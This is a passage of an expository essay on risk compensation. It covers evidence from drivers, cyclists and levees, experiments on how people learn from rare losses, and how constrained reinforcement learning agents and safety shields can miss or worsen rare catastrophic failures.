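A later analysis, from 2000, found that ABS in newer vehicles seemed to help prevent every type of crash it examined except side impacts, including the run-off-road crashes that had caused the alarm. Perhaps the brakes improved, or drivers learned to use them. If drivers had an unchanging urge to restore the old level of risk, the early pattern should have lasted.

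### Racing drivers and cyclists

Racing drivers know exactly what equipment is in their cars, and they can win by taking corners faster than their rivals dare to. If risk compensation is large in any group, it should be large among them.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examined Formula One and estimated that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, other things being equal. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged, which means that riskier driving offset their entire benefit. The response was larger for changes that made an accident less likely to kill the driver than for safety changes in general, plausibly because a driver who expects to survive a crash has less reason to avoid one.

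The other main racing evidence comes from NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) and Pope and Tollison's *"Rubbin' is racin'"* (2010) both reported that drivers took more risks in safer cars. Pope and Tollison studied the head and neck restraints that NASCAR made compulsory in 2001. Accidents became more common after the change, but drivers came out of them in better condition.

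These results come from racing drivers, who differ from ordinary drivers in both temperament and incentives. Organisers select them for their willingness to race and reward them for finishing ahead of rivals who have the same new equipment. If one driver brakes later, the others must do so too or lose places. On a public road, a driver gets no reward for arriving two minutes early, and other drivers don't have to keep up with him.

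*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether people ride more dangerously with a helmet on. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely. That could be because cautious people buy helmets, which would hide any extra risk-taking that helmets cause. This reverses the seat-belt bias, because the danger here depends more on the rider's character than on the local roads. The review is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

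### How much people take back

The studies measure different things, so averaging their offsets would be meaningless. But their results form a pattern when grouped by whether people notice their protection and what they can gain from taking more risk.

| People and equipment | Do they notice it? | Gain from taking more risk | Compensation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers with seat belts | Yes, on every trip | A few minutes | None clearly detected, partial offset possible |
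| Ordinary drivers with ABS | Often not | A few minutes | None clearly detected on public roads |
| Cyclists with helmets | Yes | A little time or convenience | Little or none |
| Taxi drivers with ABS | Probably | More fares in a shift | Possibly complete in Munich |
| Racing drivers in safer cars | Yes | Places and prize money | Large, and complete in one study |

Noticing the safety equipment is evidently not enough to produce a large effect, since everybody notices a belt or a helmet. The large effects appear among people who drive for a living. Money may not be the whole explanation, because these drivers also have more skill to use the extra safety margin and more hours to learn how big it is.

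The effect of safety equipment also depends on how free people are to take more risk. A commuter in heavy traffic can't go much faster even with better brakes, but a taxi driver on a clear road can. The formal model similarly predicted that protection encourages risk most where fear of an accident is what holds people back. For everyday equipment on public roads, a reasonable guess is that people offset less than half of the safety benefit by taking more risk, and often too little for researchers to detect. For competitive or paid driving, half or more seems plausible. Both estimates are judgements from a handful of studies, and the second relies heavily on evidence from racing.

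Wilde's theory requires the offset to be complete everywhere, at least in the long run. The seat-belt laws are the hardest evidence to reconcile with it, because occupant deaths fell and stayed down for years. His supporters could reply that deaths per mile are the wrong measure if people aim for a certain risk per hour or per year and respond to safer cars by driving further. Total US road deaths did stay roughly constant from 1983 to 1997 while deaths per mile fell.

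But Americans had many reasons to drive more in those years. The reply would save the theory only if a state's belt law made its residents drive roughly 5 to 10 percent further than they otherwise would have, which is hard to believe.

In Wilde, Robertson and Pless, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, the case for the theory includes evidence from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell for a while, then returned as drivers realised that the roads were less dangerous than they had feared. The temporary drop shows that drivers respond to danger they can perceive, but it doesn't show that they all adjust their driving to keep danger at a fixed level.

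Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, found that people in a driving simulator more than compensated for a change in risk, at least on some measures of their driving. They suggest that earlier studies failed to find compensation when drivers could do nothing within the task to offset the change. However, crashing a simulator hurts nobody, so simulators are a poor way to learn how much danger people will tolerate.

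Wilde also cites a German scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an accident that was their fault. The direct cost of accidents fell to less than a third of its previous level in the first year and stayed there for more than three decades. He attributes this to a change in the level of risk that drivers aim for. But under almost any theory, drivers would take more care if they were paid to avoid accidents. A more serious problem is that nobody observes the target level of risk directly. A defender can therefore explain any fall in accidents by saying that the target fell too, and then no accident record could count against the theory.

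The evidence supports only the limited claim that some people, in some conditions, offset part of their protection by taking more risks. That makes it worth checking for this compensation, but the evidence is far too weak to justify leaving out seat belts.

### Softened crashes and blocked floods

Racing drivers in safer cars crash more often, but each crash tends to hurt them less. Protection has the opposite effect on a town behind a levee, which floods less often but suffers more damage when it does.

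An invented example shows how this can happen even when the offset is the same. Suppose that without protection there are eight minor accidents a year, each causing 1 unit of harm, and two severe ones, each causing 10, for a total of 28. If equipment halves the harm in every accident and people respond by having twice as many accidents, the total is still 28. It is also still 28 if a barrier stops all the minor accidents but none of the severe ones, and people respond by putting 40 percent more in harm's way.

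| | Minor accidents | Severe accidents | Total harm | Worst accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 8 × 1 | 2 × 10 | 28 | 10 |
| Every accident softened, twice as many | 16 × 0.5 | 4 × 5 | 28 | 5 |
| Minor accidents blocked, exposure up 40 percent | 0 | 2 × 14 | 28 | 14 |

People have offset the entire benefit in both cases. Their worst accident is half as bad as before with the softening equipment, but 40 percent worse with the barrier.

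Cushioning equipment and levees have different effects for two reasons. First, a cushion still reduces harm in a bad crash, so people can become much more reckless before the worst crash is as severe as it was before. A levee no longer reduces the damage once water goes over the top, so any added building behind it makes that flood worse. Second, people use the extra safety differently. A racing driver who tries to overtake more often mainly causes more crashes, while someone who builds a house behind a levee increases only the loss when it floods.

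If a driver goes faster because the car cushions them better, crashes become both more likely and more violent. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so if harm rose in proportion to energy, hitting a wall about 41 percent faster would cancel the benefit of equipment that halves the harm. Few drivers on ordinary roads can speed up that much, but the equipment doesn't guarantee milder crashes, because drivers can offset its protection by going faster.

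A helmet can absorb only a certain amount of energy, so it makes little difference in a much harder blow. A cyclist who believes his helmet will save him from anything, and so rides among fast lorries, is in much the same position as the family behind the levee. He survives ordinary falls but has exposed himself to a collision the helmet was not designed for. The helmet studies give little reason to think many cyclists do this.

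Safety equipment may also protect only the person who chooses the risk. If drivers wearing seat belts compensated by driving less carefully, pedestrians would be in more accidents, with no protection from the belts.

Partial automation handles routine driving by steering within a lane and keeping a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must stay ready to take over when it can't manage. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) followed a small group of volunteers on their normal trips. After a month with a system that combined both functions, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel, as they had been at the start.

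These drivers can turn their attention to other things without driving any faster. Small errors may become rarer because the car corrects them, but a driver looking at a phone is less prepared for the rare failure than one who has been steering all along. In the terms used for floods, the distracted driver's vulnerability has risen. So far, the crash evidence is mostly weak on whether this makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

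## Experiments on learning from rare losses

A driver whose car has steered itself without trouble for a month has learned almost nothing about the rare trip on which the system will fail. Psychologists reproduce this problem in the laboratory with small gambles. Because they set the odds, they can tell when a participant has misjudged a risk, which is much harder to do for a family living behind a levee.

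Some of the misjudgement is simple arithmetic. If an activity carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each time, the chance of getting through 20 independent attempts without one is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. It takes 69 attempts before at least one disaster is more likely than not. After 20 attempts, most people who go only by their own record will therefore conclude that the activity is safe. The other 18 percent will have met at least one disaster, so they will put the danger at 5 percent or more. The estimates average 1 percent across everyone, but about four people in five underestimate the danger and the rest greatly overestimate it.

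### Reading the odds and sampling them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. Half of their 100 students at the Technion in Haifa saw the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons with hidden odds and could click them as often as they liked, drawing one result with each click. They then chose one button for a final draw that counted, with each point worth 2 cents. The experiment used six problems, and 25 students in each group answered each one.

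In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an expected loss of 3.2. Of the students who read the odds, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who learned them by sampling outcomes. Learning from experience therefore doubled students' average chance of the large loss, from 3.6 to 7.2 percent. It raised their expected loss by only about 2 percent, because the two options had similar expected losses.

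The students sampled very little, with a median of 15 clicks per problem, divided roughly evenly between the buttons. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students met that loss less often than its true odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Of the 13 who met it at least as often as expected, 6 took the gamble. Recent results also counted for more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A rare loss is seldom among the latest results, so a person who relies on recent experience can neglect it even after a long record.

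Sampling made students less likely to gamble when the rare event was escaping without a loss, so it didn't simply make people fonder of gambling. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4, 72 percent of the students who read the odds gambled, but only 44 percent of those who sampled did. The students who sampled gave too little weight to the 20 percent chance of losing nothing.

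Critics replied that these students might have reasoned well from unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar, but argue that people give rare events less weight than their probability warrants, even after accounting for sampling error. Telling people the odds can help if they simply haven't seen enough, but it will do much less if they neglect dangers they already know about.

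Plonsky, Roth and Erev (2021), in *Underweighting of rare events in social interactions*, told participants all the odds and had them play the same game many times in groups of four. A reckless option paid 1 point 98 percent of the time and lost 60 otherwise, an average loss of 0.22. A responsible option paid a certain 0 if nobody in the group was reckless, but otherwise it also had a 2 percent chance of losing 60. In the first experiment, participants chose the reckless option 91 percent of the time. This may not have been a mistake, because once somebody else is reckless, acting responsibly loses 1.20 points on average, while being reckless loses only 0.22.

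The researchers then added a third option, meant to represent a health app. It paid 2 points about nine times in ten, lost 19 points one time in ten, and gave no protection against reckless players. It was worse on average than the responsible option, whatever the other players did. Participants still chose it 62 percent of the time, and reckless choices fell to 16 percent. The app's advantage on most rounds can explain this, but ignorance of the odds can't. Plonsky and colleagues caution that in the button-clicking design, where people sample first and then choose once, rare extreme results in the sample can have more influence on that choice, not less, under some conditions.

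### Safeguards that people stop using

In the late 1990s, most buyers of new cars in Israel paid extra for a detachable front panel that made the radio less attractive to thieves. Within two weeks, most owners had stopped detaching the panel. Yechiam, Erev and Barron reported this in 2006, and Plonsky and colleagues use it as an example of people learning to be complacent.

Two weeks is too short for an owner to learn much about the risk of theft. If thieves took 2 percent of such radios a year, he would have less than one chance in a thousand of losing his in that time. But every time he parked, he learned that detaching the panel is a nuisance. Owners may have stopped detaching it because they underrated the risk of theft, or because the nuisance was greater than they had expected in the shop and they sensibly decided it wasn't worth the trouble. Their stopping is consistent with both explanations.

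When somebody else supplies protection, as with a levee, people may drop their own precautions. *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* (Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on a similar situation. In two of them, participants ran a simulated computer system for 20 periods of 10 trials each, and could pay for an update that removed the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. People who knew about automatic updates made fewer manual ones, much as households behind the simulated dikes gave up flood-proofing. This difference disappeared with experience, perhaps because the people who had relaxed became careful again, or because everyone else relaxed too. Given how people treat rare losses, the second explanation is at least as likely.

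These experiments study how people let precautions lapse. To test whether people also put more property at risk, researchers would have to let participants place more and more property behind a barrier that stops small losses, then measure the size of the first large loss.

Near misses can mislead people in a different way. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, didn't. They argue that hearing about one can make people underestimate the next danger. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports the effect among both risk professionals and the general public, in decisions about flood insurance and evacuation.

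Relaxing after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a family thinks its house is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 50 percent chance of flooding in any hurricane, for an overall chance of 30 percent. If the house stays dry through one hurricane, the family should lower its estimate for the next to about 24 percent. But if the family already knew the odds and the storm turned away by luck, it has learned nothing new about its risk and should keep the same precautions.

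People's reactions also depend on how they interpret a near miss. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied several situations, including threats to a household and a Caribbean cruise. Their abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, links riskier decisions to seeing near misses as disasters that did not occur. Participants who hear about a near miss in which the harm was obvious don't relax in the same way. A flood that stops just below the top of a levee could therefore reassure a town or alarm it, depending partly on whether people talk about the levee holding or how close the water came to spilling over.

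Real evacuations provide a partial check. In 1996 many people in South Carolina left home ahead of Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Dillon-Merrill describes a study by Dow and Cutter which found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in residents' decisions about Fran. These residents had learned that leaving was unnecessary, whereas people who stay and survive learn that staying worked. The study is therefore better evidence against a "cry wolf" effect than against complacency after a near miss.

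### The hot stove effect

Experience can also make people too careful. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analysed one cause, which they called the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. People who overrate an option keep choosing it until the results correct them, but people who underrate one avoid it and never find out that they were wrong. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to learners who still try an option they dislike, but less often.

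In a hypothetical bet, a player wins 3 points or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1 point a round. She plays until her running total falls below zero, then quits for good. Half of all players lose the first round and leave. A few more quit after later losing streaks, so about 54 percent eventually abandon a bet that gains points on average, even if none of them is afraid of risk.

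Denrell and March found that the bias against risky and new options weakens when people adapt slowly or imprecisely, or remember less reliably. Forgetting is the main source of danger in the models of towns behind levees, but here it weakens the bias, because someone who has forgotten a bad result may try the option again. However, slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad.

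The player's rule can also lead to recklessness. Suppose two activities each give 1 point 99 percent of the time. In the first, the other 1 percent of rounds bring a loss of 200 points, so players lose about 1 point a round on average and nobody should take part. In the second, the rare loss is 50 points, and players gain about half a point a round on average. People who quit when their total falls below zero will behave identically in both for the first 50 rounds. After 20 rounds, 82 percent are still playing and 18 percent have quit. The 82 percent are reckless if the rare loss is 200 points, and the 18 percent are too cautious if it is 50.

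People who learn this way are likely to be reckless when the risky choice usually turns out well and the disaster hasn't happened yet or happened long ago. They become too cautious when a bad result comes early or often and they can then avoid the situation that would give them more evidence. Watching others reduces that caution. For example, someone who moved uphill after a flood can see that their old neighbours have stayed dry for twenty years. Experimenters also find that people take more risks when they can see what they would have got from the option they rejected.

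The same reasoning applies to precautions, which people can also overuse. In the *Click or Skip* experiments, participants checked too little when most checks left them worse off, even if checking benefited them on average. They checked too much when most checks brought a small reward, even if checking harmed them on average. Outside the laboratory, many consumers check too little when they never open the terms and conditions, while drivers check too much when they look at their phones.

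One remedy is to reward the safe choice on ordinary days. Plonsky and colleagues tried this at a nursing home during the COVID-19 pandemic. When a contact-tracing app also began to save employees a little time each day, its use more than tripled and stayed high for at least four weeks. Penalties are harder to get right. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) gave people a safe option and two risky ones, and taxed the more attractive risky one. A moderate tax made choices safer, but a tax that was too high made them riskier, presumably because people moved to the other risky option.

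### Small stakes and short sessions

Laboratory experiments can separate what people believe about a danger from what they gain by ignoring it. Researchers can't separate the two by studying the spread of building in Baton Rouge, because officials there also wanted the tax revenue. Hertwig and colleagues offered both of their groups the same payoffs and varied only how the students learned the odds. Experiments also spare researchers the wait for a real disaster. *Dynamic Simulation of Hurricane Risk Response* (2013) points out that hurricanes are so rare that researchers get few chances to study how residents prepare while one is approaching.

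The stakes in these experiments were small, with a loss of 32 points costing a student 64 cents. Someone who ignores the chance of losing 64 cents might still insure a house against a much less likely flood, so the results probably exaggerate how reckless people are. The short sessions may have the opposite effect, because a student who lost points a few minutes ago has had no time to forget, while a levee can keep a town dry for generations. Hertwig and colleagues also counted any event with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare, and residents have far less experience of a 1-in-100-year flood to learn from.

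The students also sampled alone, while people outside the laboratory can share their experiences. If 20 people each make 20 attempts at something with a 1 percent chance of disaster, and the disasters are independent, the chance that none of them has had one is under 2 percent. Car owners can learn about theft this way. Residents behind a levee gain much less from asking their neighbours, because a flood hits them all at once and those who have lived there for the same 20 years have seen the same floods.

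## Why a learning agent may not learn about dangers it rarely meets

A program that learns by trial and error can also go a long time without meeting a rare disaster. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one shift for a warehouse robot that carries boxes.

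Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each delivery. This reward doesn't penalize hitting shelves or people on the way, so the robot's designers need some way to discourage harm.

### A price on violations

One way is to measure harm separately, as a cost, and to put a limit on it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the standard form of this constrained problem:

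maximise *R*(π) subject to *K*(π) ≤ *d*.

Here π is the policy, *R* is its expected total reward per episode, *K* is its expected total cost and *d* is the limit. Algorithms often solve the problem by combining the two quantities into one, called the Lagrangian:

*R*(π) − λ(*K*(π) − *d*).

The agent changes its policy to raise this combined score. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm also changes λ:

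λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − *d*)),

where η sets the size of the step. The number λ works as the price of a violation. If each collision costs 1 and λ is 20, a shortcut that allows one extra delivery per shift is worth taking only if it adds less than 0.05 to the expected number of collisions. The price rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. It can't go below zero, because the agent would then gain points by crashing. The designers choose only the limit, and the algorithm finds the price that enforces it.

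### When most batches contain no violation

This works well when violations are common enough to measure. But suppose the robot collides in one episode out of 1,000, and the designers allow only one in 2,000. The robot is colliding twice as often as allowed, yet a batch of 100 episodes has about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing no collision, and after each such batch the penalty for a collision falls.

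The algorithm has no built-in tendency to ignore rare harm, because the average update is still correct. With η set to 1, a batch without a collision lowers λ by 0.0005, and a batch with one collision raises it by 0.0095. Averaged over many batches, λ rises by 0.0005 a batch, which is the amount by which the true cost exceeds the limit. The floor at zero limits some of the decreases in λ, which makes the method slightly more cautious.

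The penalty for collisions depends partly on chance and lags behind changes in the agent's behaviour. Twenty collision-free batches in a row are enough to cancel the increase from one collision, and there is about a 13.5 percent chance that the next twenty batches will all be collision-free. While the penalty falls, the agent keeps training and can drift towards faster and more dangerous routes before the next collision raises the penalty again.

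A batch without a collision also gives the agent no direct evidence about which actions lead to one. To update the policy, the algorithm multiplies λ by an estimate of how each small change in behaviour would affect the cost. If every episode in the batch had zero cost, the simplest such estimate is zero, so raising λ has no effect. Many algorithms reduce this problem with a critic, a second network that predicts future rewards or costs and so retains some information from earlier batches.

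Tangri and Calliess (2026) analyse how fast the noise grows in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. When an algorithm only counts violations, the variance of its estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is proportional to 1/(*pN*), where *p* is the chance of a violation and *N* is the number of episodes. For the robot, *pN* is 0.1, so the standard deviation of the measured collision rate is about three times the true rate. The problem gets worse as the agent gets safer, and at one collision in 10,000 episodes, 99 percent of batches contain no collisions.

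Larger batches reduce the noise but add to the delay. The robot would need about 100,000 episodes for every update of λ to reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the true rate. Reusing old episodes reduces the number of new ones needed, but the old ones come from earlier versions of the policy, which may have been more or less dangerous than the current one. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that frequent updates based on a large stock of such episodes made λ overshoot badly in preliminary tests.

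Overshoot can occur even without rare events. Stooke and colleagues explain that λ adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ then stays high after the cost has dropped, and the two can oscillate throughout training. They damp this by making λ also respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. That should help when each batch gives a reliable measure of the cost, but it is less likely to help the warehouse robot, whose measured cost is zero nine times out of ten.

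### What the cost measure hides

Even a perfect estimate of the expected cost would not show how bad the worst episodes are. The table compares three invented policies for the robot. Policy A often brushes against shelves. Policies B and C almost never touch anything, but they take a blind corner at speed and occasionally hit something there. B and C differ in how much damage those collisions do.

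| Policy | Episodes with a violation | Cost of each violation | Expected cost | Value at risk, 1% | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 100 |

A and B have the same expected cost, so a limit of 0.1 allows both, and the agent will choose whichever makes more deliveries. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to expected-cost limits because they can permit rare catastrophes in individual episodes.

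Conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average loss over the worst 1 percent of episodes, distinguishes the two policies. Out of 100,000 episodes, the worst 1 percent is 1,000. Under policy A, each of these has a loss of 1, so the average is 1. Under policy B, 100 of them have a loss of 100 and the other 900 have no loss, so the average is 10.

The result depends on which formula for CVaR is used. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two: an integral over the worst fraction of outcomes, and a shorter one that averages all costs at or above a cut-off. They agree when costs vary continuously. But policy B's cut-off for the worst 1 percent is zero, so the shorter formula averages over every episode and returns 0.1, which again hides the difference.

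Value at risk is the level that the cost exceeds in no more than a stated share of episodes. At 1 percent, it is zero for B and C, so both look harmless. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) points out that the measure doesn't quantify costs beyond its threshold.

Counting violations is the most misleading of these measures. By that count, policy C is a hundred times safer than policy A, although its expected harm is ten times higher. A rule that allows violations in at most 1 percent of episodes would forbid A and permit C.

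Such rules are common because they are easy to state. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, design a system that keeps the probability of breaking a constraint below a chosen threshold, for example by keeping a language model's harmful responses below 1 percent. A single threshold gives the same weight to a rude answer and a dangerous one. The framework allows a separate threshold for each constraint, so a developer could set a much stricter one for dangerous answers, but only after sorting the harms by severity.

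### Three ways a safeguard can make a failure worse

A safeguard might leave an agent with a worse rare failure in three ways, each of which can occur without the others.

**The shield removes evidence of danger.** A shield, which many researchers call a safety filter, blocks an agent's unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues build theirs in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the agent's unsafe choices.

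When a shield corrects an agent's unsafe actions, the agent may not learn which of them are more dangerous. Suppose a shield limits a robot to 2 metres per second near shelves. Whether the agent proposes 3 or 10, the robot drives at 2 and earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and proves that an accurate critic assigns the same value to all unsafe proposals that the shield replaces with the same safe action. The agent then has no reason to prefer 3 to 10. But if the shield stops working, a crash at 10 metres per second has about eleven times the energy of a crash at 3.

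*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) notes that a filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions from the agent and also keeps near-collision states out of the training data. An agent that chooses from a list of safe actions avoids the first problem, because it gets no credit for actions it never took, but it still gets no practice at recovering from a near collision.

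None of this matters while the shield works. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained and used with the same perfect shield can perform as well as the best safe policy and never fails. They call a shield perfect if it steps in only when an action would take the agent to a state from which it could no longer be sure of staying safe. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter, but likewise finds no problem if the filter stays on.

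The proof is a good answer to the complaint that shields must make agents perform worse. It doesn't settle what happens when a shield has gaps, because it assumes there are none. Engineers build shields from models of the environment, and a model can omit a wet floor or a new type of forklift. This is the residual risk of a shield, and the missing evidence makes it more serious. (The next section covers what happened when researchers switched shields off.)

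**Optimisation moves the agent to the edge of what is allowed.** If driving closer to the shelves saves time, the best policy will usually be to drive as close as the limit allows. Many shields have the same effect, because they replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, which lies on the boundary of the safe set.

Suppose a robot without a shield loses points for collisions and learns to pass shelves at a distance of 25 centimetres, because its steering wanders by up to 10 centimetres. A shield that reliably prevents any gap below 10 centimetres allows the robot to pass at exactly 10. If a faulty sensor later overstates every gap by 12 centimetres, the robot without a shield still clears the shelf, but the shielded one hits it. More data about collisions wouldn't have prevented this, because passing at 10 centimetres was the best choice as long as the shield worked. Similarly, the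 agent in the earlier model of choice was right to turn extra safety into more activity.

The shield makes the failure worse only if it replaces a margin that the robot would otherwise have learned to keep. An unshielded robot rewarded only for deliveries, with no penalty for collisions, would drive even closer to the shelves, so any working shield would be an improvement.

A limit on how often violations occur ignores how severe they are. Suppose policy A makes 100 deliveries per shift, policy C makes 95, and a third policy that drives slowly everywhere makes 80. Without a limit, the robot uses policy A. If its designers allow violations in no more than 1 percent of episodes, it switches to policy C. Small collisions nearly disappear, but the worst collision does a thousand times as much damage, and expected damage rises tenfold. The robot may make this switch even with perfect information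 about every policy, because C meets the limit and makes more deliveries than the slow policy.

The result depends on the rewards. If C had made 105 deliveries, the robot would have chosen it even without the limit, so the limit would have changed nothing. If the slow policy had made 96, the limit would have made the robot safer in every respect.

### How this differs from human risk-taking

People generally have to notice a protection, such as antilock brakes, before they take more risks because of it, but a learning agent can come to rely on a shield without knowing it has one. In the setting that Oh and colleagues study, the shield is part of the environment, and the agent learns which actions earn rewards there. It doesn't need to represent danger or feel safe to do this.

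The agent's behaviour has a different cause from complacency, though it may look similar, and some remedies for people have no direct equivalent. A town can put up signs showing how high the last flood reached, but an agent of this kind can't read them, so its designers have to change its data, its objective or the limits on its actions.

The closest human parallel is in the experiments on rare losses, where people who sampled only a few outcomes often missed the rare one. Agents have an advantage over those people, and over neighbours behind a levee who have all lived through the same floods, because they can learn from dangers that only one of them has met. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, propose that agents share a record of their catastrophic mistakes, so that no agent in the group repeats another's mistake.

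### Limiting the worst outcomes

When a measure ignores severity, the direct remedy is to limit CVaR instead of the expected cost or the number of violations. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes uses in healthcare, where such a limit can apply to rare but severe side effects of treatment. In the table, a CVaR limit of 5 would permit A but forbid B and C.

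But the agent has to estimate CVaR from the same scarce data. In a batch of 100 episodes, the worst 1 percent is a single episode, so under policy B the estimate is zero in about 90 percent of batches and usually 100 in the rest. The true value is 10. Tangri and Calliess find that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows as 1/(ε*N), where ε is the fraction of worst outcomes it covers, so a stricter limit makes the estimate noisier.

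In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) use moderately bad outcomes to estimate extremely bad ones. They fit a standard curve from extreme value theory to the losses above a chosen threshold, then extend it to losses too rare to appear in the sample. They tested this on hedging, in which a neural network trades to offset losses on a financial contract. Policies trained this way behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies in normal conditions and lost less in extreme ones.

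The extrapolation depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose 10 percent of episodes have a cost above 20, and their costs exceed 20 by an average of 5. If the tail is exponential, the formula that Pérez Mendoza and Godin use gives an average cost of about 48 for the worst 0.1 percent of episodes. If the tail is heavier, with a shape parameter of 0.3 instead of 0, the same average excess gives about 75. Distinguishing between the two curves takes a lot of data.

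The method also assumes that the same curve describes ordinary losses and disasters. That is plausible for financial markets, where a crash is a very large fall in price, but doubtful for the robot, because its scrapes against shelves are little help in predicting how often it will hit a person at a blind corner. Policy B has no moderate losses, so the method has no data from which to extrapolate.

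Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the tail by using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity can be far above its average, given only its average and variance. The inequality guarantees that the cost exceeds a limit in no more than 2 percent of episodes if the average cost is at least seven standard deviations below that limit. If costs followed a bell curve, about two standard deviations would be enough. Assuming a bell curve would have been dangerous, though, because in one of their tests it predicted a violation rate about two million times lower than the real one.

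This caution reduces performance. In a simulation of a four-legged robot with a limited battery, their method exceeded the energy limit in 0.2 percent of episodes and earned a reward of 81. A similar method that counted violations earned 203 but exceeded the limit in 3 percent of episodes, above the 2 percent target. The inequality holds for any costs with a finite average and variance, but those two numbers can be estimated reliably only if costs are common enough. For a 2 percent target, Tangri and Calliess consider costs common enough when more than 2 percent of episodes have some cost, which is easily true of energy use. If 999 episodes in 1,000 have zero cost, as under policy B, the variance is as hard to estimate as the violation rate.

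### Supplying the missing failures

Designers can also expose the agent to failures it would rarely encounter on its own. If they make dangerous situations a hundred times more common in a simulator, the robot's collision rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent, and fewer than one batch in 30,000 will contain no collision. They have to give each of these dangerous episodes a hundredth of its normal weight, or the agent will learn to act as if the danger were a hundred times more common than it really is.

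Setting the weights requires an estimate of how common the situation really is. If it is three times as common as the designers think, the agent will underestimate the expected harm from it by a factor of three. An inaccurate simulator adds more errors, and no simulator will include a failure that nobody thought of.

Gadipudi and colleagues use a related method for robots that have to avoid one another. They generate artificial states in which robots are about to collide, compute the shield's action in each one, and train the policy to copy it, so no robot has to come close to a real collision. They also train the policy on the actions the robots carried out, not the ones it proposed, so it isn't rewarded for an unsafe proposal that the shield corrected.

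For robots that can change velocity instantly, the method has a proven limit on the probability of a collision without the shield. The limit depends on how well the artificial states cover the situations the robots later encounter. If the worst mismatch is a situation that occurs five times as often in use as in training, the limit is five times looser. If a situation arises that the training never sampled, there may be no guarantee. The policy also learns the shield's mistakes. The method is therefore better suited to an agent that will have to work without its shield than to one whose shield was wrong from the start.

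Shperberg and colleagues let an agent make each catastrophic mistake only once. The agent records the action and the state in a table, and from then on the shield blocks that action in that state. They argue that methods based on expected cost either allow an agent to repeat its mistakes or, with a very strict limit on that cost, lead it to avoid them by doing almost nothing.

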